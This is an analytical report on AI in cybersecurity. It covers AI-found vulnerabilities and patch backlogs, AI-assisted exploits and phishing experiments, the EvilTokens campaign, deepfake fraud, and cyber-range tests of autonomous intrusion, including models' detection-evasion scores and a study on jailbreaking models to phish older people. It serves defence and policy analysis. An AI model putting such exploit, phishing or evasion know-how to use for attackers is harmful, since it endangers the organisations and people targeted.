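Google uses an AI agent called Big Sleep to look for software vulnerabilities and CodeMender, which uses Gemini, to fix them automatically. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* cites both as evidence that AI can help defenders, but it doesn't give the number of flaws either has found or fixed.

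### What Mythos Preview found

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000, which also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but the larger figure is a better guide to the price because nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

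Mythos Preview was also much better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had tried several hundred times to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and succeeded twice. Mozilla had since patched the flaws. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. A month earlier, the company had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, a difference that favoured defenders. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

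*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on the programme through which it shared the model, says that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

### Where the work piles up

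Someone who finds a flaw has to confirm it and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers write a patch and test that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and then every user has to install it. Anthropic says that the limit on progress used to be finding flaws and is now confirming, reporting and patching them.

Anthropic's own figures for open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers, support this. The May figures in the table come from Anthropic's update and from its disclosure dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026). The later figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), based on a check of Anthropic's public ledger almost five months after the launch.

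| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | Almost five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the model found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,500 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 202 |

The last figure may be too low, because Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when its ledger listed only 202. Even 421 is less than 2% of the candidates.

Confirming a finding takes skilled people. By May, six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 candidate flaws that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% of those checked to be real flaws and confirmed a high or critical rating for 62.4%. Anthropic then writes a detailed report for each confirmed flaw. By convention, researchers wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or until about 45 days after the patch if that is sooner, to give users time to update.

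Maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. DARPA's finalists submitted a patch in 45 minutes. The two figures measure different things, but much of the gap is probably the time maintainers need to understand a drafted patch, test it and prepare a release. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security tool used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

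Keeping a flaw secret before reporting it gives only limited protection, because attackers can find it too. Garrity found that maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other people had found the same flaws.

Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, questions Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings it had checked were real. He points out that the ledger has more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). However, withdrawn entries make up only 9% of the ledger, which fits Anthropic's claim well. The main uncertainty is about the 2,096 reported flaws that nobody has confirmed as fixed, since maintainers may still reject some of them.

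Schneier's evidence on severity is stronger. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model put 91.5% in the top two categories and the maintainers only 51.3%. In April, Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases, but maintainers may know better than outside contractors whether an attacker can actually reach the faulty code. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier also objects that Anthropic withholds the details others would need to check its figures. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but outsiders still have to take its word for most of the total.

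### The burden on volunteers

People can also overwhelm a project with reports by using AI tools other than Mythos Preview. During 2025, curl, a free data-transfer tool built into a great many products, received so many worthless AI-written reports that on 1 February 2026 it closed its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities. The project had asked people to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting it.

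According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), junk reports mostly stopped after curl returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March, but reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. Nearly all of them now involved AI, and most were of high quality. About 15–16% identified a real vulnerability, slightly more than before the flood of AI reports, and a larger share of the rest identified an ordinary bug.

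At that rate, the maintainers still have to read six or seven reports for each vulnerability. Better reports may even mean more work, because maintainers can quickly reject an obviously worthless report but have to write a patch for a good one. Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, a record for the project. In an informal poll, people from more than 20 other projects, including the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend.

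Mythos Preview also scanned curl and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg, quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, found the word "confirmed" amusing because the model itself had done the confirming. Garrity counts three false positives, one ordinary bug and one real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to contradict the 90.6% from Anthropic's larger check, but they show how many reported vulnerabilities people may still have to rule out, even in code that experts know well.

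PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, also depends on a small security team. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that volunteers and contractors read every report and try to reproduce the problem before reaching a decision. AI lets people produce reports faster, but the team still has limited time to review them.

### The surge in patches

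Software publishers are now releasing far more fixes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which examined vulnerabilities from January 2025 to August 2026, found that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, as reported in Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). According to Anthropic, the security company Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many patches as usual in one release.

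In a speech in early November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

The NCSC had warned earlier in the year of a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI exposes flaws built up over decades. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* says the agency advised organisations to patch internet-facing systems first, automate updates where they can and prepare to patch more often. The agency also warned that some old systems may no longer be worth keeping if nobody can secure them.

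For Harrow's two administrators, more patches mean more evenings without remote access. They can't treat every update as an emergency, and Google observed exploitation of only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. But they have to choose which patches to install first before anyone knows which flaws attackers will use.

### The exposure window

The exposure window puts a number on the cost of waiting. If both times count from the day the maker releases a patch, then for one system and one vulnerability:

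exposure window = max(0, days to patch − days to exploit)

"Days to patch" is the number of days until the organisation installs the patch, and "days to exploit" is the number of days until a working exploit first exists. The result can't be less than zero, because a system patched before an exploit exists is never exposed. The following numbers are illustrative.

| Exploit appears | Organisation installs the patch | Exposure window |
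|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 14 | 4 days |
| Day 1 | Day 14 | 13 days |
| Day 1 | Day 2 | 1 day |
| 7 days before the patch | Day 2 | 9 days |

In the first two rows, Harrow works at the same pace, but a faster exploit more than triples its exposure. Patching within two days removes nearly all of it. The last row uses the average time from patch to exploitation that Mandiant reported, which was minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began a week before the patch. Against a zero-day like that, even very fast patching leaves more than a week in which only other defences can help, such as limiting what each account can reach.

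Attackers can exploit a flaw soon after it is publicly disclosed. Hacktron, an AI research agent, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Markovic reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven days. An organisation that took 14 days to install the patch would have been exposed for at least ten days. The case shows that a defender's discovery can help attackers if users are slow to update, though it does not show that the attackers used AI themselves.

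Patches can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed and work back to the flaw. This used to take skill and time, but language models can now do much of it. In November, Google described a group that had automated the whole sequence from patch to attack.

To compromise an exposed system, an attacker still has to find it, and the exploit has to work there. The formula also treats an exploit as either existing or not, but an exploit may work only on certain versions or settings. Rushed patches are risky too, because an update that breaks the gateway could stop work at Harrow as effectively as some attacks.

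### The first zero-day exploit judged to be AI-developed

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Several criminal groups were planning to use it against many targets at once. The exploit let someone who already had a valid password skip the second proof of identity in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

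Google was highly confident that the criminals had used AI to help find the flaw and write the exploit, although it did not believe they had used Gemini. The script contained far more explanatory comments than criminals usually write, and its layout resembled a textbook example. It also gave the flaw a severity score that the model had apparently invented. The flaw itself came from a developer's mistaken assumption about whom to trust, a kind of error that models can find and fuzzers tend to miss.

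This is good evidence that a model wrote at least part of the script. The evidence that AI found the flaw is weaker, because a person could have noticed the mistaken assumption and then asked a model to write the code. In the report's terms, the exploit also falls slightly short of a real attack, because Google found it while the criminals were still planning.

Other groups use models mainly on known flaws. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thinks this gave the group more exploits than it could have managed without AI.

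### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The PHP case shows that AI can make an old flaw urgent, and that a large number of exploits may mean little. On 21 October, the PHP project released patches for two critical vulnerabilities, known together as PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, under certain conditions, the vulnerabilities let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

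The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, and at least one was already known. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they did not seem exploitable. According to *A structural failure* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026), the developers could not agree on a fix for one of them, and the work stalled for months.

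In 2026, the security firm Calif audited PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. Whittaker says Calif used AI to help develop working exploits. A working exploit was enough to make a neglected fix for a 2024 bug urgent, so AI could change the bug's importance without having discovered it. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes how someone then broke the agreement to keep the flaws secret until the patches were ready.

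*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit the flaws began on 17 October, four days before the patches. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared in the days after the patches were released, but according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), most did not work and were probably AI-generated. A model can produce code that looks like an exploit much more easily than code that works against a normally configured server.

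*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) describes the same gap between attempted and successful attacks. As of 23 October, dozens of experts said that no attempt had succeeded, and the security company Sophos had withdrawn a report of a successful one. Most public exploits worked only in laboratory conditions because, elsewhere, a standard protection that shuffles the layout of a program's memory blocked them. VulnCheck had bypassed this protection with considerable effort and knew of no other public or commercial exploit that could do so.

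That difficulty gave defenders time they badly needed. The day after the release, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services online with affected versions and about 1 million with a fixed one. Attackers were also scanning for vulnerable servers, so they could have had target lists ready if a reliable exploit appeared. By 30 October, Whittaker wrote, a wave of mass hacking had largely not happened.

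### How far AI explains the rise

Google's counts of exploited zero-days have risen sharply in 2026, after several years with no clear upward trend. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) lists 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 (about 8 a month) for 2025. Otto reports that the average rose to 11 a month earlier in 2026 and that Google counted 22 in August.

One month is weak evidence of a trend. If zero-days appeared independently at an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 would occur by chance only about once in 400 months, so August would probably reflect a real change. But zero-days are not independent, since attackers sometimes use several in one campaign. Investigators can also count only the zero-days they detect, and some investigators now use AI to find them, so a higher count may partly reflect better detection.

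Zero-days account for less than half of the rise in exploitation. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. Its monthly averages imply that about 31 of those in 2025 were not zero-days, or fewer than 3 a month, compared with about 53 in 2026, or nearly 7 a month. The monthly rate of exploitation of vulnerabilities that were already public therefore more than doubled. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes Google's researchers, who said the increase was not due to "a flood of new zero-days".

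Google says it "is possible" that attackers are using language models to turn patches and public announcements into exploits more quickly. That caution seems right. The probable AI-developed zero-day and the automated campaign show that attackers can use AI in this way, but they do not show what share of the 141 exploits involved it. An attacker who tidies up a script before using it may leave no sign of a model's help. More disclosures also give attackers more flaws to choose from, so defenders' use of AI could raise the number of attacks even if attackers used no AI.

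There is stronger evidence, from Anthropic's partners as well as from curl, that AI has increased the number of flaws people find, but AI is not the only cause of the increase. Greig reports that submissions to the main US vulnerability database had already grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that a handful of companies account for many of the disclosures in 2026. Nobody knows exactly what share of flaws are found with AI, because vulnerability records have no standard label for these flaws and cloud companies often fix them without publishing a record.

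Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI could let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google's researchers think this is largely because people often point their AI agents at the most sensitive software, so the difference does not necessarily mean that AI is better at finding serious flaws.

In November, British officials said experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries. Google's figures are compatible with that, since disclosures doubled between January and August while the monthly number of exploited flaws was about two thirds higher than in 2025. The NCSC still expects far more incidents in the coming months, because attackers can now find and exploit long-neglected flaws on a much larger scale.

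## AI in phishing and impersonation

Even a fully patched gateway would not protect Harrow Valves from a caller who persuades its help desk to reset a password. Social engineering is much older than AI, and a skilled fraudster could always write a convincing email given a few hours. Language models let fraudsters write one with far less effort and without the language mistakes that used to give many of them away. The models can also research the target and keep up a conversation, and related tools can copy a person's face or voice.

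Attackers use models to research their targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers it calls UNC6418 use Gemini to look for email addresses and login details. Soon afterwards, UNC6418 sent phishing emails to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. APT42, an Iranian state group, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that might get a reply. Other attackers asked models to map the finance, security and personnel departments of large companies. As of February 2026, Google had not seen any state group gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat, so the models probably helped mainly by saving labour.

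Fraudsters also use models in longer conversations, where they build trust before asking for anything. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists, one of whom documented people abducted to scam factories in Southeast Asia and forced to use language models on their targets. The experiments described below all tested single emails, so they didn't measure how much a conversation adds to a scam's success.

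### When a target is worth approaching

A fraudster who is after money has reason to approach a target only if

probability of success × gain > cost of the attempt

Suppose a phishing message has a 1% chance of getting $200 from its target. It brings in $2 on average, so the attacker loses money if researching and writing it costs $5, but makes $1.95 if that costs $0.05. By lowering this cost, AI can make a target profitable even if it writes no better than a person. This matters most for people with modest savings, because wealthy targets were already profitable.

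Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, put numbers on this for spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to one person. They divided success into two steps, a click and a payment:

expected revenue = chance of a click × chance that a click leads to payment × payment

One study compared the profit from phishing emails written by experts and by an AI model. In its experiment, about 54% of recipients clicked in both cases. The study assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment and that each payment is $136. The 2.35% is a median from ordinary marketing, used because there was no credible figure for fraud. On these assumptions, either kind of email brings in about $1.70 on average. An expert email takes half an hour of work, which costs $2.74 even at an average Russian wage, so it loses about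 a dollar. An AI email costs $0.14, including a minute of a person's time, and makes a profit of about $1.58.

The attacker also has to build the system, which the researchers priced at $16,120. At a profit of $1.58 an email, the attacker would need about 10,200 targets to recover that. But a later and much larger trial had a click rate of about 10%, which, with the other assumptions unchanged, cuts the profit to about $0.18 an email and raises the number of targets needed to about 90,000. If only 0.6% of clicks led to payment, the lowest rate the researchers considered, the attacker would lose money on every email. Criminals can avoid most of the development cost by renting a ready-made kit.

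### Experiments that counted clicks

Heiding and colleagues tested phishing emails on 101 people, recruited mainly through universities and each offered a $5 gift card or donation. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails and explained the deception afterwards. They split participants at random into four groups of about 25. In the group sent an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% when a person could correct the system's work.

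The tie between AI and experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because with groups this small, a real difference of 20 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI system wrote a different one for each person. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a journal article, reports the same click rates, but the experiment dates from 2024.

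Heiding and Lermen later sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers had agreed to join a behavioural study on emails. Each received one to three emails, 268 in total, and 12 people (11%) clicked, a rate of about 4.5% per email. Nobody received a human-written email for comparison, so the experiment shows that AI-written phishing can deceive older people, but not that it works better than human-written phishing. The paper describes the 12 as "compromised", although clicking only took them to a page about the study.

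*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on tailored emails. The study tested 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its compulsory phishing training. Employees knew that an exercise was coming but not when.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by language models | 3,177 | 330 (10%) |
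| Tailored by a researcher | 99 | 24 (24%) |
| Generic, by a language model | 1,735 | 65 (4%) |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 (4%) |

Unlike the 2024 experiment, this one gave the person and the models the same task and the same information, and the person did more than twice as well. But the person took seven minutes per email, while the models took about 45 seconds and cost $0.03. The models were small enough to run on the team's own hardware, so a criminal with a leading model might do better.

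Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring emails with AI almost triples the click rate. That probably overstates the effect, because only people with information about them online could receive a tailored email, while most people who received a generic one had no such information online. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have information online. Their click rate averaged about 6%, ranging from 3.3% to 7.6% across six subgroups. Among comparable people, tailoring therefore seems to have somewhat less than doubled the click rate.

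Tailoring the emails made almost no difference for the third of employees with the most information online. About 6% of them clicked on tailored emails, and between 5% and 6% clicked on generic ones. Czybik and colleagues found that models given a long profile tended to paraphrase and drift off topic, which made the emails less specific.

Czybik and colleagues cite two other field tests, which compared generic emails. In one, with 36,699 recipients, more than 30% clicked in some cases, particularly at smaller companies. In the other, with 9,129 recipients at a university, AI-written emails matched human-written ones. Click rates depend heavily on the recipients, the email and any advance warning, so comparisons within one experiment are more informative than comparisons between experiments.

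Some researchers ask people to rate phishing emails instead of testing whether they fall for them. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails. The researchers did not measure clicks, for ethical reasons. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) knew that they were rating simulated phishing. People asked to judge an email are already paying attention to it, so neither study can show how many would fall for it in everyday conditions.

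### From a click to a loss

After clicking, the victim usually still has to enter a password, approve a login or send money, and the attacker has to get the money out before anyone stops the payment. Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, which is two or three payments per 100 clicks. One of the older volunteers who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

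An attacker who wants to get into a company may need only one compromised account. A 4% click rate would therefore give Harrow little reassurance, since eight of its 200 employees would still have clicked.

### EvilTokens

The largest well-documented AI-assisted phishing campaign of 2026 used a service called EvilTokens. Criminals could rent it through the messaging app Telegram for $1,500 plus $500 a month, according to Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*. It launched in February, and Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. Roberts (2026) reports in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* that criminals used it to defraud businesses including real estate firms, banks and healthcare providers.

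EvilTokens exploited a login method meant for devices such as smart televisions and printers, where typing a password is awkward. The device shows a short code, which its owner enters in a browser on another machine. EvilTokens customers sent victims a code for a login that the criminals had started. Victims who entered it on Microsoft's real login page gave the criminals access to their email, and changing the password afterwards did not necessarily end that access.

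In April, Microsoft reported on a campaign consistent with the emergence of EvilTokens. The attackers used generative AI to tailor emails to each victim's job, with subjects such as invoices or manufacturing. Microsoft attributed the campaign's success mainly to automation that made the login trick more reliable. Attackers had already used the same trick in early 2025. Nobody has published click rates for the AI-written emails, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

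AI may have mattered more after the break-in than during it. EvilTokens could summarise and translate a stolen inbox, find conversations about payments, identify who could authorise them and suggest whom to impersonate. Microsoft says this used to take criminals days or weeks and now takes minutes. In the break-even condition, AI therefore lowered the cost of turning access into money as well as that of gaining access. Even so, the attackers in the April report pursued only some of the accounts they had compromised, mostly those of people in financial or executive roles.

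In September, Microsoft used a court order to take the service offline, seizing 50 websites and disabling another 150 domains. London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men, who were later released on bail. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) calls the service one of the leading phishing platforms. The number of inboxes measures how many victims there were, but not how many lost money or how many received an email written by AI.

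### Copied faces and false employees

The best-known deepfake fraud took place in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company. An employee received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in the United Kingdom, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the officer and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million), and discovered the fraud after checking with head office.

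Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage and added fake voices. If so, the case is good evidence that copied faces and voices can overcome the suspicion raised by an email, but not that criminals could hold a live conversation using several fake faces. It is also a single, very large case, and thousands of failed attempts would have attracted much less attention.

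Some fraudsters use AI to get hired. North Korea places workers in remote technology jobs abroad under false identities, mainly to earn money for the government. In July 2024, KnowBe4, an American security training company, disclosed that it had hired one of them. The applicant had passed four video interviews and submitted a stock photograph altered with AI. KnowBe4 noticed when the new employee's laptop began loading malware, and said no data was lost.

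Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work once hired. This allowed people who could not write good code or professional English to keep such jobs. The deception is harder to notice than a single false message because the employer receives real work and has little reason to investigate. North Korean groups also pose as employers. Google saw one group, UNC2970, use Gemini to research job roles and salaries at defence and security companies for its fake recruiters.

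### How much phishing is written by AI

Published estimates of the share of emails written with AI vary widely. In 2025, KnowBe4 reported some use of AI in 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed. The same year, the email-security company Barracuda, working with university researchers, put the share at 51% for spam but only 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster impersonates a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. The companies examined different kinds of email and used different definitions. An email that a person wrote and a model corrected for grammar counts as showing "some use of AI", even though AI may have added little to the danger.

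Most such figures come from a detector that judges the text. Google could attribute a zero-day exploit to AI partly because the script contained so many explanatory comments, but a two-line email about an invoice offers few clues of that kind. Given the detector's true and false positive rates for AI-written text (TPR and FPR), a researcher can estimate the true AI share from the share it flags:

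AI share = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a detector catches 90% of AI-written phishing emails and flags 15% of all phishing emails, the true AI-written share depends on how often it wrongly flags human-written ones. The share is about 16% if the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, but only about 6% if it wrongly flags 10%. Barracuda could check its detector on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people almost certainly wrote. This is a sensible method, but the false positive rate may have changed since then, because people's writing and the templates that criminals share change over time. A rising trend on such a chart is therefore better evidence than any single percentage.

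A whole service can also be labelled "AI-powered". Euronews' *Global police operation disrupts AI-powered cybercrime subscription behind $40 million losses* (2026) describes RedVDS, which rented out virtual computers for $24 a month and affected hundreds of thousands of Microsoft accounts. Some customers used AI tools alongside these computers, but the $40 million figure is for losses linked to the service, whether or not AI caused them.

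### Logins and payments

The safest defences work even when the phishing email is flawless. Phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey, uses a secret stored on the employee's device, and the device uses that secret only with the website it was created for. An employee who lands on a convincing copy of the login page therefore has nothing useful to give the attacker, whether a person or a model wrote the email.

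A passkey would not necessarily have stopped EvilTokens, because its victims logged in to Microsoft's real page. Microsoft also recommends blocking the device login method wherever an organisation does not need it. Blocking it causes little disruption in most offices, but the organisation first has to find out which meeting-room screens depend on it. After an attack, Microsoft advises temporarily disabling the account, because existing access can continue for up to an hour after an administrator cancels the user's sessions.

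For payments, the equivalent defence is confirmation through a second channel. If Harrow's clerk receives a request to change a supplier's bank details, the clerk telephones the supplier on a number already on file. A copied voice does not help the fraudster, because the call goes to the real supplier. Replying to an emailed request would not work if the fraudster controls the inbox, as EvilTokens customers did, and neither would calling a number given in the message. At Arup, a call to the chief financial officer's usual number before the first transfer would probably have exposed the fraud. The case for this check is based on how such frauds work, not on controlled trials, and the check fails if staff skip it whenever a senior person claims to be in a hurry.

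### AI mail filters

Heiding and colleagues also tested models as phishing filters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false positive rate could be as high as about 15%, which would make the filter unusable. The model caught every phishing email written by human experts but only 81% of the kind most people receive.

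The university's commercial spam filter did far worse, flagging only 1 of 3,949 emails from the experiment by Czybik and colleagues. They had arranged for the filter to let their emails through during the experiment. Filters often depend on known malicious text or links, and tailored emails have no repeated text to recognise. The researchers note that their emails did share a pattern, because they reused sender names. A filter that compares emails across many inboxes could detect such patterns even when each email looks harmless by itself, but perhaps only after the first ones have arrived.

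Shutting down the services that send phishing emails can also help. According to Microsoft's *email threat landscape q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026), phishing linked to a service called Tycoon2FA fell by 92% after a disruption in March 2026. But its customers may have moved to other services.

### Staff training

Large trials suggest that the usual forms of phishing training achieve little. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Some employees who clicked on a simulated phishing email then saw a training page, a common method called embedded training. It did not make them more resistant, and they may even have become more likely to fall for later emails.

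*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) found that phishing training had a very small benefit. The study ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital group. Some employees received embedded training, which appears when someone falls for a simulated phishing email. On average, their failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of employees who received no training. Many closed the training page almost at once, which helps explain the result.

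Czybik and colleagues cite studies that disagree about whether phishing training works. At their university, 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients clicked in two phishing exercises in 2024, compared with 4.1% for a similar generic email in the new study. They suggest that training may have helped, but acknowledge that holidays and unused accounts could also explain the lower rate. The exercises had mostly prepared staff for generic emails, and BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the researchers work, recommends adding tailored emails.

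Training may still be worthwhile if it teaches staff to report suspicious messages quickly or to follow the payment check, although click rates measure neither. But it is a poor main defence because somebody will eventually click. BIFOLD therefore also advises organisations to assume in their planning that personalised phishing will compromise some accounts. For Harrow, that would mean limiting what the clerk's account can access and requiring a second person to approve any large payment.

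## Tests of how far models can carry out an intrusion alone

After getting in through a clicked link or an unpatched gateway, an intruder still has further steps to carry out, such as the lateral movement at Harrow Valves. Researchers test how much of this work a model can do without a person's help. Much of the public evidence comes from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

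### From single puzzles to whole networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a single target, such as a faulty website, to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 such tasks at four difficulty levels. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually need more than ten years' experience. Before April 2025, no model could complete a task at the hardest level. A year later, Mythos Preview completed tasks at that level 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

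Puzzles are easy to score and repeat, but each one tests a skill in isolation. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticises them as unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing the monitoring that a real intruder has to avoid. An agent could do well on them and still get stuck on the second machine of a real network.

Some of these tests are also now almost too easy for the best models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the model-testing company Irregular, reports that this OpenAI model averaged 100% on single tasks in attacking networks and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 94% and 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the newer model was hardly better at avoiding detection, scoring 52% on evasion tasks compared with 51% for the older one.

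Other tests ask a model to exploit known flaws in real software. According to the security company MindFort, ExploitBench uses 20 serious vulnerabilities in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and requires the model to run its own code in real versions of Chrome. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100%. But information about old flaws is often public, so a model may have seen it in training. The model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memory may explain part of that gap, although the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit. Neither version tests what an attacker does after the exploit works.

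Cyber ranges test how far a model can carry out an intrusion alone. The model gets a goal and has to plan an attack, link many steps together and recover when something fails. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps and ends with the theft of data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones.

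Ranges take a long time to build, so testers have only a few. AISI treats comparisons based on ranges as weaker evidence than those based on its larger set of puzzles. When a run stalls, it is also hard to tell whether the agent lacked the skill for one step or lost track of a long plan.

### Why success can come suddenly

Suppose an agent gets one try at each of the 32 steps, and each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of completing the attack is then

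p^32

On the range, an agent with a 90% chance of success at each step finishes about 3% of its runs, while one with a 99% chance finishes about 72%. The two models' puzzle scores would differ only modestly.

Real agents can retry, though. If an agent notices each failure and can make up to k independent tries at every step, the chance becomes

(1 − (1 − p)^k)^32

| Success rate per try | Attack completed with one try per step | Attack completed with up to two tries per step |
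|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

In this calculation, one retry helps the 90% agent as much as an improvement to 99% would. Testers usually limit how many tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, an agent can use. This budget matters so much in these tests because a larger one allows more tries.

The calculation is still too simple. Retries are not independent, because an agent that does not understand a protection may fail on the tenth try for the same reason as on the first. Steps also differ in difficulty. An attack with 31 trivial steps and one step that succeeds 3% of the time also has an overall success rate of 3%, but getting better at the trivial steps would not raise it. In most ranges a failed try uses only time and tokens, but on a real network it may also alert someone.

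### Results on The Last Ones

In early 2026, the best-performing model on The Last Ones was Claude Opus 4.6. It completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps with a budget of 100 million tokens per run, but never finished all of them.

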